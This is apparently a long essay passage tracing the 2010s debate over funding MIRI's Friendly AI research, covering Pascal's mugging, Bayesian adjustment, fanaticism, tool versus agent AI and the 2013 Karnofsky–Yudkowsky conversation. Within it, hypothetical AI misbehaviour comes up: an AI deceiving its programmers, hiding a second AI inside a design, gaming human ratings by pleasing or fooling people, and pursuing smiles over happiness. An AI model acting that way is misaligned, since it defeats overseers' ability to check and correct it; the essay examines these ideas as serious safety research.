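If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula reduces to *X*/(1 + σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup>). Suppose somebody estimates that a gift will do 1,000 units of good. If the standard error is 10, the donor should expect 1,000/101, or about 9.9. If the standard error is 1,000, so that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate, the donor should expect 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001.

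In Karnofsky's version of the mugging, the error is always as large as the claim. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so the mugger does worse by naming a larger number. People often assume instead that the estimate has a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless. This leaves 0.0001 times the claim, which still grows without limit as the claim grows. For a claim of one million, it leaves 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about 0.000001.

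He didn't expect donors to calculate this in practice, because nobody knows the right prior for charities. He also trusted his intuitions more than the formula. One was that a donor who takes rough estimates at face value gives charities an incentive to publish a big number and hide the details.

### Does it depend on the shape of the prior?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that some of Karnofsky's examples should practically never happen. When a precise estimate of 1,000 is combined with a prior centred on 0, the formula gives 9.9, which is nearly ten standard deviations from what the donor expected and 99 standard errors from the estimate. Yudkowsky thought a person who got such a result should conclude that one of the assumptions was wrong instead of accepting a value between the two.

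MIRI paid for a longer reply, Kaas (2013), *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Kaas warns that people may already have lowered their estimates to allow for their own doubts, so a donor who lowers them again would count those doubts twice. But he mainly objects to the normal prior's very thin tails, which make a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10<sup>22</sup> times less likely than the mean itself. Carl Shulman had pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. A normal prior would have made this real difference seem almost impossible.

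We can test how much this matters by keeping Karnofsky's method and changing the prior. Suppose every option is worth at least 1, and the chance that it is worth more than *x* is *x*<sup>−1.5</sup>. This power law, whose exponent Kaas also uses, has a much thicker tail than the original prior. The average option is worth 3.

| Estimate | Result with the normal prior (average 0) | Result with the power law (average 3) |
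|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with a standard error of 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.03 |
| 1,000, with a standard error of 10 | 9.9 | about 1,000 |

With either prior, the rough estimate barely changes the donor's beliefs, because it is only 1.65 times as likely to come up if the true value is 1,000 as if it is zero. Karnofsky's advice to give very rough estimates almost no weight therefore doesn't depend on a thin tail, but his treatment of the precise estimate does, since a donor with the thicker-tailed prior should believe that estimate.

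If the prior's tail is thicker still, the mugger can win by making a larger claim. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1.5, a rough claim of 1,000 is worth about 64 and an equally rough claim of one million is worth about 2,100. The dividing line is an exponent of 1, at which a claim ten times as large is exactly a tenth as likely. Karnofsky and Kaas agreed that the crucial question was which side of this line the prior falls on. Karnofsky thought that any prior with an exponent below 1 would have strange and problematic implications.

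Kaas argues that charities like MIRI can do well even if a claim's probability falls faster than its size grows, which is the case that favours Karnofsky. Using the exponent of 1.5, he compares an aid charity that claims to save 1,000 lives per million dollars with one that claims to save 100,000 by reducing the risk of extinction. The second claim is a hundred times larger and, before any evidence, a thousand times less likely, so it needs evidence only ten times as strong to be equally attractive. That is a demanding standard for a speculative research programme, but not an absurd one.

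He also proposes a thought experiment to show that people's priors aren't as extreme as they think. A magic coin always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we can save, and is otherwise fair. If 40 heads in a row would persuade you that we have such a future, you can't have started with a probability much below one in a trillion. This works for the size of the future, but is less relevant to whether a particular institute can save it, which Karnofsky doubted most.

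Karnofsky answered that he agreed with the title. He said his adjustment was a reason to reject a charity that relied on the stakes instead of a good argument, and that he had always thought a charity with a good argument could pass.

### "Medium probability"

The institute's leaders didn't accept the "even a chance" argument either. When Karnofsky posted GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky commented that he had told colleagues "over and over" to stop using the argument. He said people who couldn't argue for a "medium probability of a large impact" shouldn't bother. He objected that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge value shuts down debate, since whoever does it no longer has to answer criticism, and listeners can fairly suspect that further debate would have gone badly for that person.

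Yudkowsky still thought that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI. He thought smarter-than-human AI would very probably have an enormous effect, and he believed that people could do something about it. But even if AI was very likely to matter, the institute's research might not be. One reader asked what donors should do if they thought the institute's chance of success was small. Yudkowsky suggested that they look for another organization with better odds. If they couldn't find one, they should pick the most competent people working on the problem and gamble on them, because doing nothing was "unacceptable". For those donors, his advice was similar to the argument he had just rejected.

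Another reader tried to show that a likely disaster may be a poor cause to fund. In the reader's example, AI has a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity and we have a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing it, while another danger has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and we have a 1 per cent chance of preventing that. Work on AI would then have a 0.09 per cent chance of saving humanity and work on the other danger a 0.05 per cent chance, so the example favours AI, although the reader thought it favoured the other danger. The reader was right that the two factors must be multiplied, and the institute had argued far more about the probability of disaster than about the chance of preventing it.

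Kaas, too, denied that MIRI was gambling on a tiny probability. A single dollar is very unlikely to decide the outcome, but the same is true in political campaigns and medical research, and nobody calls those Pascal's muggings. The relevant probability is that of the whole effort succeeding. Kaas wrote that MIRI didn't think its work was likely to fail and would have chosen another strategy if it had.

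The argument came up again in 2015, when a critic called Matthews attacked work on AI risk for relying on tiny chances of saving 10<sup>54</sup> people. He objected that nobody can tell whether a donation lowers the risk by 10<sup>−17</sup> or by a number dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that people in the AI risk movement generally agreed that such arguments were shaky, and didn't depend on them or use them very often.

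This brings the dispute back to the size of the probability. If the institute's leaders said their chances were fairly good, they had to argue for that. Karnofsky's estimates suggest that the two sides were far apart. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical. He also thought that if the institute built an AI on a theory that 100 of the world's best experts had checked, the chance of disaster would still exceed 90 per cent. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the theory is both relevant and sufficient is below 1 per cent, even before considering whether anyone can find it in time. That is a poor chance, but Pascal's mugging relies on much smaller ones.

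### What does it cost to say no?

Philosophers have since found it surprisingly hard to reject tiny probabilities on principle. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, each of which seemed clearly worth making, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works less than one time in 10<sup>21</sup>, and you die that night.

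Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. *Reckless* theories recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of something big enough. *Timid* theories sometimes allow you to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories are *non-transitive*, meaning A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

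Wilkinson (2022, *In Defense of Fanaticism*) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, mainly because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches it. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how close the universe already is to the ceiling. A donor deciding whether to fund AI research might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though the research can't affect that.

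Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century, setting the threshold at 1 in 10,000, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. Smith argues that no one can be perfectly precise, so a sensible rule must let people treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should apply to the threshold. If you may ignore anything below it, you may also ignore anything slightly above it, and by repeating this step you could ignore any probability. He adds that our intuitions about small risks are poor. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

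Monton argues that taking every bet with a good expected value works over many repetitions, but that we live only once, which is too short a time to win bets that almost never succeed. Wilkinson answers that in ethics the bets are spread over countless people, so some will succeed. This reply helps less with Friendly AI than with most causes, because everyone who funds the same theory succeeds or fails together. Humanity would need billions of separate long shots at 1 in a billion for some to succeed reliably.

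The case for fanaticism also has weaknesses. According to Beckstead and Thomas, reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, though restricted versions of them support it. He concludes that every consistent view is very strange. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reject fanaticism and argue that a person's attitude to risk may reasonably depend on how much is at stake. This contradicts one of Wilkinson's premises, that multiplying all the outcomes by the same amount should never change which gamble is better.

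### Programmes at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion

Most of this disagreement doesn't matter for a programme with reasonable odds of success. Suppose a programme costs $10 million. At the $2,000 a life that Wilkinson uses in an example, the same money would save 5,000 lives from malaria. The programme succeeds if it prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened.

| Chance of success | Expected lives saved, counting the 7 billion people alive in 2011 | Expected lives saved, counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives |
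|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 700 million | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 million | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 1 in a billion | 7 | 10 million |

If the programme's chance of success is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, it beats malaria prevention by a wide margin, even if future people count for nothing. The break-even chance is about 1 in 1.4 million. A donor who believes either of the first two chances can prefer the programme without counting astronomical numbers of future people or adopting a theory of fanaticism. Neither chance is small enough to be ignored under Buffon's rule, and a ceiling on value makes no difference unless it is very low.

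Karnofsky's adjustment can still matter here because it depends on how good the evidence for the figure is. A donor might reasonably prefer a programme with a well-supported 1 in 1,000 chance of success to one whose founder has guessed 1 in 10.

If the chance of success is 1 in a billion, whether to fund the programme depends on which theory the donor accepts. A fanatic who counts future lives funds it. A donor who uses Buffon's threshold treats the chance as zero. Someone who puts a ceiling on value funds it only if the ceiling is more than a billion times the value of saving those 5,000 lives. By Karnofsky's method, the estimate is nearly worthless, since nobody can tell a chance of 1 in a billion from 1 in a trillion.

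People who ignore small probabilities have to apply their rule to the whole programme, not to each gift. If a programme has a 1 in 10 chance of saving everyone, and 10,000 donors fund it with $1,000 each, each donor has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. If all of them ignored probabilities that small, nobody would fund the programme. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for focusing on the distant future.

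Donors to a programme with a 1 in a billion chance of preventing extinction would need to be confident that its chance of *causing* extinction is even smaller, and nobody could be confident of that. Karnofsky thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction. If it did have an effect, he expected it to increase the risk, because he believed the institute was neglecting a safer way to build AI.

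## Was formal theory the only route to safe AI?

Karnofsky's belief in a safer way went against one of the main reasons for funding the institute. Whpearson had sketched that reason in the 2010 thread. If any AI built without a theory of Friendliness ends in disaster, even a poor chance of finding the theory is the best chance there is. Yudkowsky had written in December 2008 that using deep insight to build an AI that makes only provably safe changes to itself was "the only way I can see" to hit such a small target. By 2013 the institute was less tentative. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives its message about Friendly AI as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

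The argument has three premises about the first AI able to improve itself: it will improve too fast for people to correct it, no other AI will be strong enough to undo what it does, and its goals will be bad for humans unless its makers take extraordinary care over them. If all three are true, the makers have to get the goals right before they switch the AI on. To show that this requires a mathematical theory, supporters also had to show that testing and practical safeguards would fail. That claim became the most disputed part of the argument.

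### The three premises

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) listed his positions without trying to justify them. He expected an intelligence explosion that would carry an AI close to the limits of its hardware. He thought this might take a week, but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. A two-gigahertz processor performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>17</sup> in two years, and he regarded everything from a week to a century as a narrow range.

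A takeoff lasting two years would give everybody else far more time to respond than one lasting a week. Robin Hanson pointed out in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping such a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented. If the takeoff is that slow, the premise that nobody can stop the first AI depends partly on how well its programmers can keep it secret.

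Other people doubted that each improvement would lead to further ones. One commenter gave the example of a program that learns to speed up a common kind of loop. It can speed up its own code once, but then gains nothing more from the discovery. Programmers had used tools of this sort for decades. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* compares a self-improving AI to a Babylonian mathematician who lives on inside a supercomputer and is supposed to discover modern physics. More computing power would speed up his search but wouldn't help him decide where to look.

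Yudkowsky thought that an AI whose builders had only "shallow insights" would alter itself haphazardly and its values would drift. Eventually it would be clever enough to stop the drift, and would permanently keep whatever values it had by then. Muehlhauser had written with Anna Salamon that self-improving AI may be "detrimental by default", because human values are very hard to specify and may be no easier to teach by reward and punishment. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard found this too pessimistic about machines' ability to learn what people value. Even people within the institute differed in how confidently they stated the conclusion. Muehlhauser and Helm say only that designing the AI's goals "may be the only lasting solution".

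### A 40 per cent chance of being 40 per cent safe

Fox and Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, asked whether practical safeguards might be more promising. They were not hostile to the institute, and Sotala did some work for it. As they understood the plan, the institute would develop a perfect theory and then turn it into a working AGI before anyone else built one. They doubted the second step. The AGI projects they could examine, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were big and messy, and a team willing to build that way would probably finish before one that had to follow a theory. They also expected the institute's own AI to need rough approximations once it ran on a real computer, so its builders would want practical safeguards too.

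They therefore wanted some effort to go into *heuristic safety*, meaning imperfect measures for imperfect AIs, such as ways to contain an AI while it is still weak. To show why, they compared a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety with a 40 per cent chance of achieving a measure that is 40 per cent safe. The overall chances of a good outcome are

$$0.10 \times 1.00 = 0.10 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.16.$$

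Heuristic safety has a better chance of success than formal theory, and Fox and Sotala added that people could work on both. If the theory is ready one time in ten and people otherwise fall back on heuristic safety, which works 16 per cent of the time, the chance of a good outcome is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24 per cent.

Like the anonymous commenter's inequality in 2010, this comparison of the two routes uses numbers that nobody had measured. Let *q* be the probability that heuristic safety always fails, as supporters of the theory claim. The heuristic route then has a 0.16(1 − *q*) chance of a good outcome, which is below 0.10 whenever *q* is above 37.5 per cent. A donor who thinks there is an even chance that only theory can work should therefore choose the theory, as long as its 10 per cent chance of a good outcome is realistic.

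Yudkowsky's reply begins "Lots of strawmanning going on here". He denied that he was holding out for perfect safety and objected instead to the 40 per cent figure. He had seen many people propose measures that sounded to them as if they might have a 40 per cent chance of working, when he knew the chance was zero. He thought such figures came from describing the problem in ordinary English, so vaguely that many things seem possible. In his view, anyone who works out the details discovers that they aren't, but people who are content with 40 per cent never do that work. He advised them to pick one subproblem and solve it in a way that would let them know they had solved it.

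This is good advice for a researcher, but as an argument it requires readers to trust his judgement of other people's ideas, which the reply doesn't describe. If every proposal so far has failed, that is evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that no proposal will ever work. The same standard counts against the theory, because nobody had worked out its details either.

### A billion chances to fail

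Yudkowsky also gave an argument that readers could check for themselves. An AI that improves itself changes its own code again and again, and each change might damage its goals. Let ε be the chance of damage from each change, and assume that it doesn't depend on what happened before. The chance that the goals survive *n* changes is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

Yudkowsky imagined a billion changes. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the chance that none fails is about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent.

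| Risk from each change | Chance of no failure in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

An engineer would need hundreds of billions of trials to confirm the figure in the last row by testing.

Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because it avoids this build-up of risk. In a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI quotes, he explained that a proof isn't certain, since its axioms may contradict each other. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Likewise, a billion changes would be as reliable as ten if the AI proved each one safe. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory behind the proofs is wrong, all the changes share that one risk, so the total risk is 10 per cent instead of nearly 100.

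A commenter answered that the failures of a heuristic design wouldn't be independent either, because the design either contains a flaw that damages the AI's goals or it doesn't. If there is a 60 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of success is still 40 per cent after a billion changes, which is Fox and Sotala's estimate. Ten successful changes would be some evidence that the design is sound, but little evidence that it has no flaws that strike rarely. The commenter also said that an AI might get better at checking its changes as it gained computing power. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with every change, the total risk is only about 2 per cent, however many changes follow.

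The number of changes also matters. A billion changes in a week would leave 0.6 milliseconds for each. If the AI instead makes a thousand larger changes, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per change gives a 99 per cent chance of survival.

Another commenter expected later versions of the AI to find and fix the mistakes of earlier ones. Somebody replied that a mistake in the part of the AI that judges changes might lead it to approve more mistakes. Later that year, in a conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky added that an AI's false beliefs cause failed predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect, but nothing in the world contradicts a goal in this way. If 10 per cent of an AI's goals change, the other 90 per cent don't reveal the error. This is the strongest part of the case, because it explains why ordinary debugging might repair everything except the goals. It doesn't rule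 out designs that check their goals against something outside themselves, such as the people who built them.

Several people in the thread wanted layers of safeguards, so that an error in one wouldn't be fatal. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of failures independently, only 1 failure in 1,000 gets through all three. But a machine much cleverer than its builders might find a single trick that defeats every layer, and then the extra layers add little. Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards, such as a tripwire that goes off when the AI starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers, but only as a way to discover that the main plan had failed. He thought that people who corrected the fault and carried on would be committing suicide.

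Someone from the institute agreed in the same thread that an AI would need several layers of safety, and said that the institute's own AGI design probably wouldn't be ahead of anyone else's. In that case, the theory would help only if another group used it. Yudkowsky said in the October conversation that he had never had much hope of handing results to "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world.

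One supporter argued that people would eventually need the theory even if AIs improved slowly, because AIs whose values nobody had specified would still end up in control. This may be right, but a slow takeoff weakens the case for relying on theory alone. With decades instead of weeks, people could use heuristic safety methods in the meantime and perhaps get help from the AIs themselves.

### Would a proved design be safe?

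The only-route argument also rests on the assumption that the theory will work if somebody finds it. Karnofsky's first objection in 2012 was that it probably wouldn't, and this lay behind his estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster. The mathematics might fail to capture the values the programmers had in mind, or those values might prove disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen, even if the mathematics captured them perfectly. The AI's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that shows up only after the AI has changed the world a great deal. More generally, Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results.

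In Fox and Sotala's example, there is a 10 per cent chance of finding the theory and a 10 per cent chance that it works if found, so the overall chance of success is 1 per cent. At those odds, a donor would have to be about 94 per cent sure that heuristic safety always fails before preferring the theory.

Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his 90 per cent. Instead he quoted Wei Dai, who feared that people would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof, or in the definition of safety it relied on. Dai wrote that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to do such proofs. He expected proofs about AGI to be much more error-prone, and he didn't think there would be decades to improve them.

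MIRI's 2013 post describes several of these failures. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system efficiently could also factor very large numbers, which mathematicians assume is too hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system is much easier to break if an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's proof hadn't covered that possibility. In other cases, attackers have exploited a system's error messages or the amount of electricity a computer uses. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 a team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of one of its main theorems, and nobody noticed an error in the proof until another team showed in 2009 that the scheme was easy to break.

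MIRI concluded that nobody could ever build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, though proofs would still give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. It suggested that perhaps only the top layer of an AI, which controls the rest, would need to be simple enough for such proofs.

Dai's comparison is a good reason to think the theory less likely to work, but designers who work without proofs make the same kinds of mistakes. Cryptographers could recover from theirs because other people attacked published systems and reported what they found, and the designers could then build better ones. If the first AGI allows only one attempt, neither formal theory nor design without proofs has that advantage. Karnofsky's answer was to look for a kind of AI that people could experiment on.

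### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored an obvious candidate for safe AI, which he called a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He contrasted tools with *agents*. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data, but a tool then explains that action and its likely results to the user, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could run as a tool, and that an AGI could too. He argued that people could inspect such an AGI's reasoning and that it would have no motive to trick them. He even expected it to help with the problem of Friendliness.

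Some people had objected that a self-improving AI is bound to become an agent, but Karnofsky thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. If it needed more data, it could ask for it instead of going out to collect it. Others predicted that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against such programmers instead.

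Muehlhauser, who reviewed a draft, said Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the argument about tools in the second group.

Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that an AI that made suggestions without acting sounded safe only because people were describing it in English. Google Maps has a simple job, since its designers know what a route is and how to measure it. A general planner would need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, a way to search among far more plans than it could examine, and a way to explain the one it chose. To do better than people, it would probably also have to invent new programs. Researchers, for example, wrote special software to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, which took them about 30 years.

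The explanations worried him most. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible games. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, people can't check for themselves that the resulting protein folds as the planner predicts. Programmers could tell the planner to prefer plans that people understand, but then it needs a way to score its explanations. If the score depends on how good the outcome seems to the user, a false explanation that leads to such an outcome may score highest. If it depends on how happy the user is, the highest score may go to advice to take drugs.

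Yudkowsky also disputed that most software consists of tools. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within millionths of a second. People overlook this kind of software because it runs without their input.

His reply argues convincingly that a tool AGI would take a lot of careful design work by people with much the same skills as the institute was looking for. But he left open whether such a tool was the best approach, which is a much weaker position than claiming that only a proved design can work. A donor could accept everything in his reply and pay for specialists in AI safety, but want them to work on something other than the mathematics of ideal agents.

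### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who all doubted MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements, which all five had approved.

Steinhardt wasn't convinced that designers have to build safety in from the start. He said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Muehlhauser compared AGI to autopilot software, whose designers choose a very different architecture than they would if they only wanted something that worked. Yudkowsky thought that builders who start from safety can still use whatever parts they like in many places. He thought that if somebody had already built an AI that is a big conglomerate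 of parts, the builders of a Friendly one might be able to reuse some of them, but probably couldn't add safety to the whole.

Amodei and Yudkowsky were closer on AI parts that learn from data than either side's reputation suggested. Amodei was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a trained vision system, even though nobody could say exactly how such a system recognized things. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable using one in a Friendly AI if Google built and sold it. Yudkowsky said he basically would, provided that its makers understood the learning algorithm and that the system only described the world. He became nervous when learned parts chose actions, most of all when those actions included rewriting the AI. He also said that present-day algorithms would worry him much more on a computer the size of the moon.

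They were further apart on testing. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees only while conditions stayed the same. If you draw from a barrel a thousand times without a failure, you can be fairly confident about the next draw, but an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from that barrel. He returned to his smiley-face example from 2004. The AI passes 10,000 tests while it can get smiles only by making people happy, but goes wrong as soon as it can make smiles directly.

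Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He argued that the world changes constantly, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei added that an AI would need a detailed model of people to make them smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal. He was right that skill doesn't guarantee good goals, and ordinary commercial pressure mainly removes AIs that lack skill. The example shows a weakness of judging an AI only by its behaviour, which could be remedied by a proof or by looking inside the AI.

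Steinhardt agreed that giving an AI the right goals was a real problem, and expected people to have good reasons to solve it before AI surpassed humans. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. When Steinhardt couldn't name anyone, Yudkowsky predicted that there would still be no one to name in 30 years. Steinhardt then mentioned programs that infer a driver's goals from how the driver steers. The prediction failed quickly, since by 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, were training programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Yudkowsky would probably not have counted this as a solution, because he had argued to Steinhardt in that conversation that an AI that learns what people agree with also learns every way of fooling them into agreeing.

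Amodei and Steinhardt found it fairly plausible that people would build an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky thought a version without goals might be possible but would take about 50 years longer than Friendly AI. He expected AIs to help design themselves, and didn't see how a system without goals could do design work. Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already had help from software such as proof assistants.

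They discussed at length whether people could catch such an AI planning something harmful. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that designs a facility to cure malaria and includes the seed of a second AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people could find it by asking the first AI to predict what would happen with and without that part. Yudkowsky feared that the explanations would be too long and strange to follow. Still, he said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's workings were easier to make transparent than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. Because the machines in question didn't exist yet, people could settle much of it only by building some and looking inside.

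Steinhardt also thought MIRI described the problem in a way that put other researchers off. In notes MIRI (2014) published of a January 2014 conversation, he said he would start from the harm that badly engineered systems do and ask how to avoid "unacceptable software errors" as people come to rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but said some people weren't excited about it.

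### The AI that people built

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Today's leading AIs are neural networks that learn nearly everything from data, including how to act, and nobody writes their goals as a formula. They are made largely of the kind of learned parts that made Yudkowsky nervous.

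The premise that one AI will be decisive now looks weaker, because several companies are publicly building AIs of similar ability, though one of them could still pull ahead. The premise that AI will quickly improve itself remains unsettled. AI now does part of the work of developing its successors, which is more than many critics expected, but people are still involved and progress has taken years so far.

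There is still support for the view that safety takes deliberate work, which bears on whether goals go wrong by default. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins by claiming that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". That claim is compatible with a heuristic approach to safety, which much of the field has taken. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, told Wiblin that people who wanted to work on AI safety once had to be theorists or policy specialists, but that there are now useful, concrete tasks for people with almost any skills. Nobody has yet tried the results of that work on an AI far more capable than people in every respect, the case Yudkowsky was arguing about.

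## Was it better to start early or to wait?

A donor could believe that the world would one day need a theory of Friendliness and still think 2011 was too early to pay for it. Karnofsky suggested this in a phone call that May to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the transcript, which both men edited afterwards, he compares making tools for safe AGI then to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He expected people working with computers to outdo unaided people in every field, including the study of intelligence, before computers could work alone. By the time anyone could build an AGI, researchers would probably have better ways of thinking about it, and theory written without them would be obsolete.

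A year later this became his third objection to the institute. Karnofsky added that specialized AI might change the world so much that the old theory no longer applied. He also suggested that something like Friendliness might come with any successful AGI, because programmers tend to call software intelligent only when it does what they want. He thought programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how much it helped people. This view has held up fairly well, since companies now train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, although an AI can also earn a good rating by just pleasing people.

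Tallinn put the chance of everyone dying in an AGI disaster at 10 per cent or more. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, and said that even if it was the wrong time to build the tools, doing nothing would be much worse. Amodei, also on the call, doubted that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what happened. He said that if there was a bomb, the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

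In the August 2010 thread, a commenter had made a similar point with aircraft. If fixed-wing aircraft are impossible, there is little use in studying ailerons, and if helicopters are possible, people should study tail rotors. The commenter thought slow progress in AI would let people experiment and find out which kind of machine they had to make safe.

The comparison fits some parts of the institute's programme better than others. Work on how an AI keeps its goals while rewriting its own code is like work on tail rotors, because it assumes a machine that has explicit goals and understands its code. Asking what humans value is more like asking where the aircraft should go. People could start on that question without knowing the machine's design, though they would eventually have to put the answer in a form the machine could use.

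### Hanson's case for saving

Robin Hanson made the economic argument for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that people will know more about the problem later and that money saved until then will buy more work on it. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, it makes sense to build a field only shortly before you need it, and people usually anticipate problems well when they have a concrete design to look at.

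Hanson allowed one exception, for the possibility that a single AI might suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful without warning. All the useful work would then have to come before that moment. He thought this unlikely, because most innovation comes in many small steps. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks why people who also reject the sudden scenario still want early work on control. He points out that if a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

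Hanson's advice depends on having plenty of time. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Even if takeoff is gradual, the warning may come too late to train researchers and do the research. Hanson also said he didn't mind groups with relatively small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. The institute was such a group in 2011, so his objection applies much better to the large field of 2022 than to the small one Karnofsky was judging.

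Karnofsky suggested that donors save their money in a fund with "existential risk" in its name, to pay for suitable organizations later. He thought anyone who accepted his criticisms would do more for the institute's mission by withholding money than by giving it, partly because this would give the institute an incentive to improve.

In a 2019 online exchange with Hanson, one commenter pointed out that researchers can't save their labour the way donors save money. Someone who doesn't work on AI safety this year doesn't produce an extra researcher in ten years. The commenter also expected plenty of funding to appear once the danger was clearer, so later donors would struggle to find qualified people to pay. Saving money is most useful if the field will later be short of funding rather than researchers.

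### Ord's reasons for acting early or late

Supporters replied that nobody could promise the extra time. One wrote in the August 2010 thread that people would have to work out what they value even if AGI was a thousand years away, and that they should hurry because the deadline might be near. That is a reason to start some work early, but it doesn't show which work should come first.

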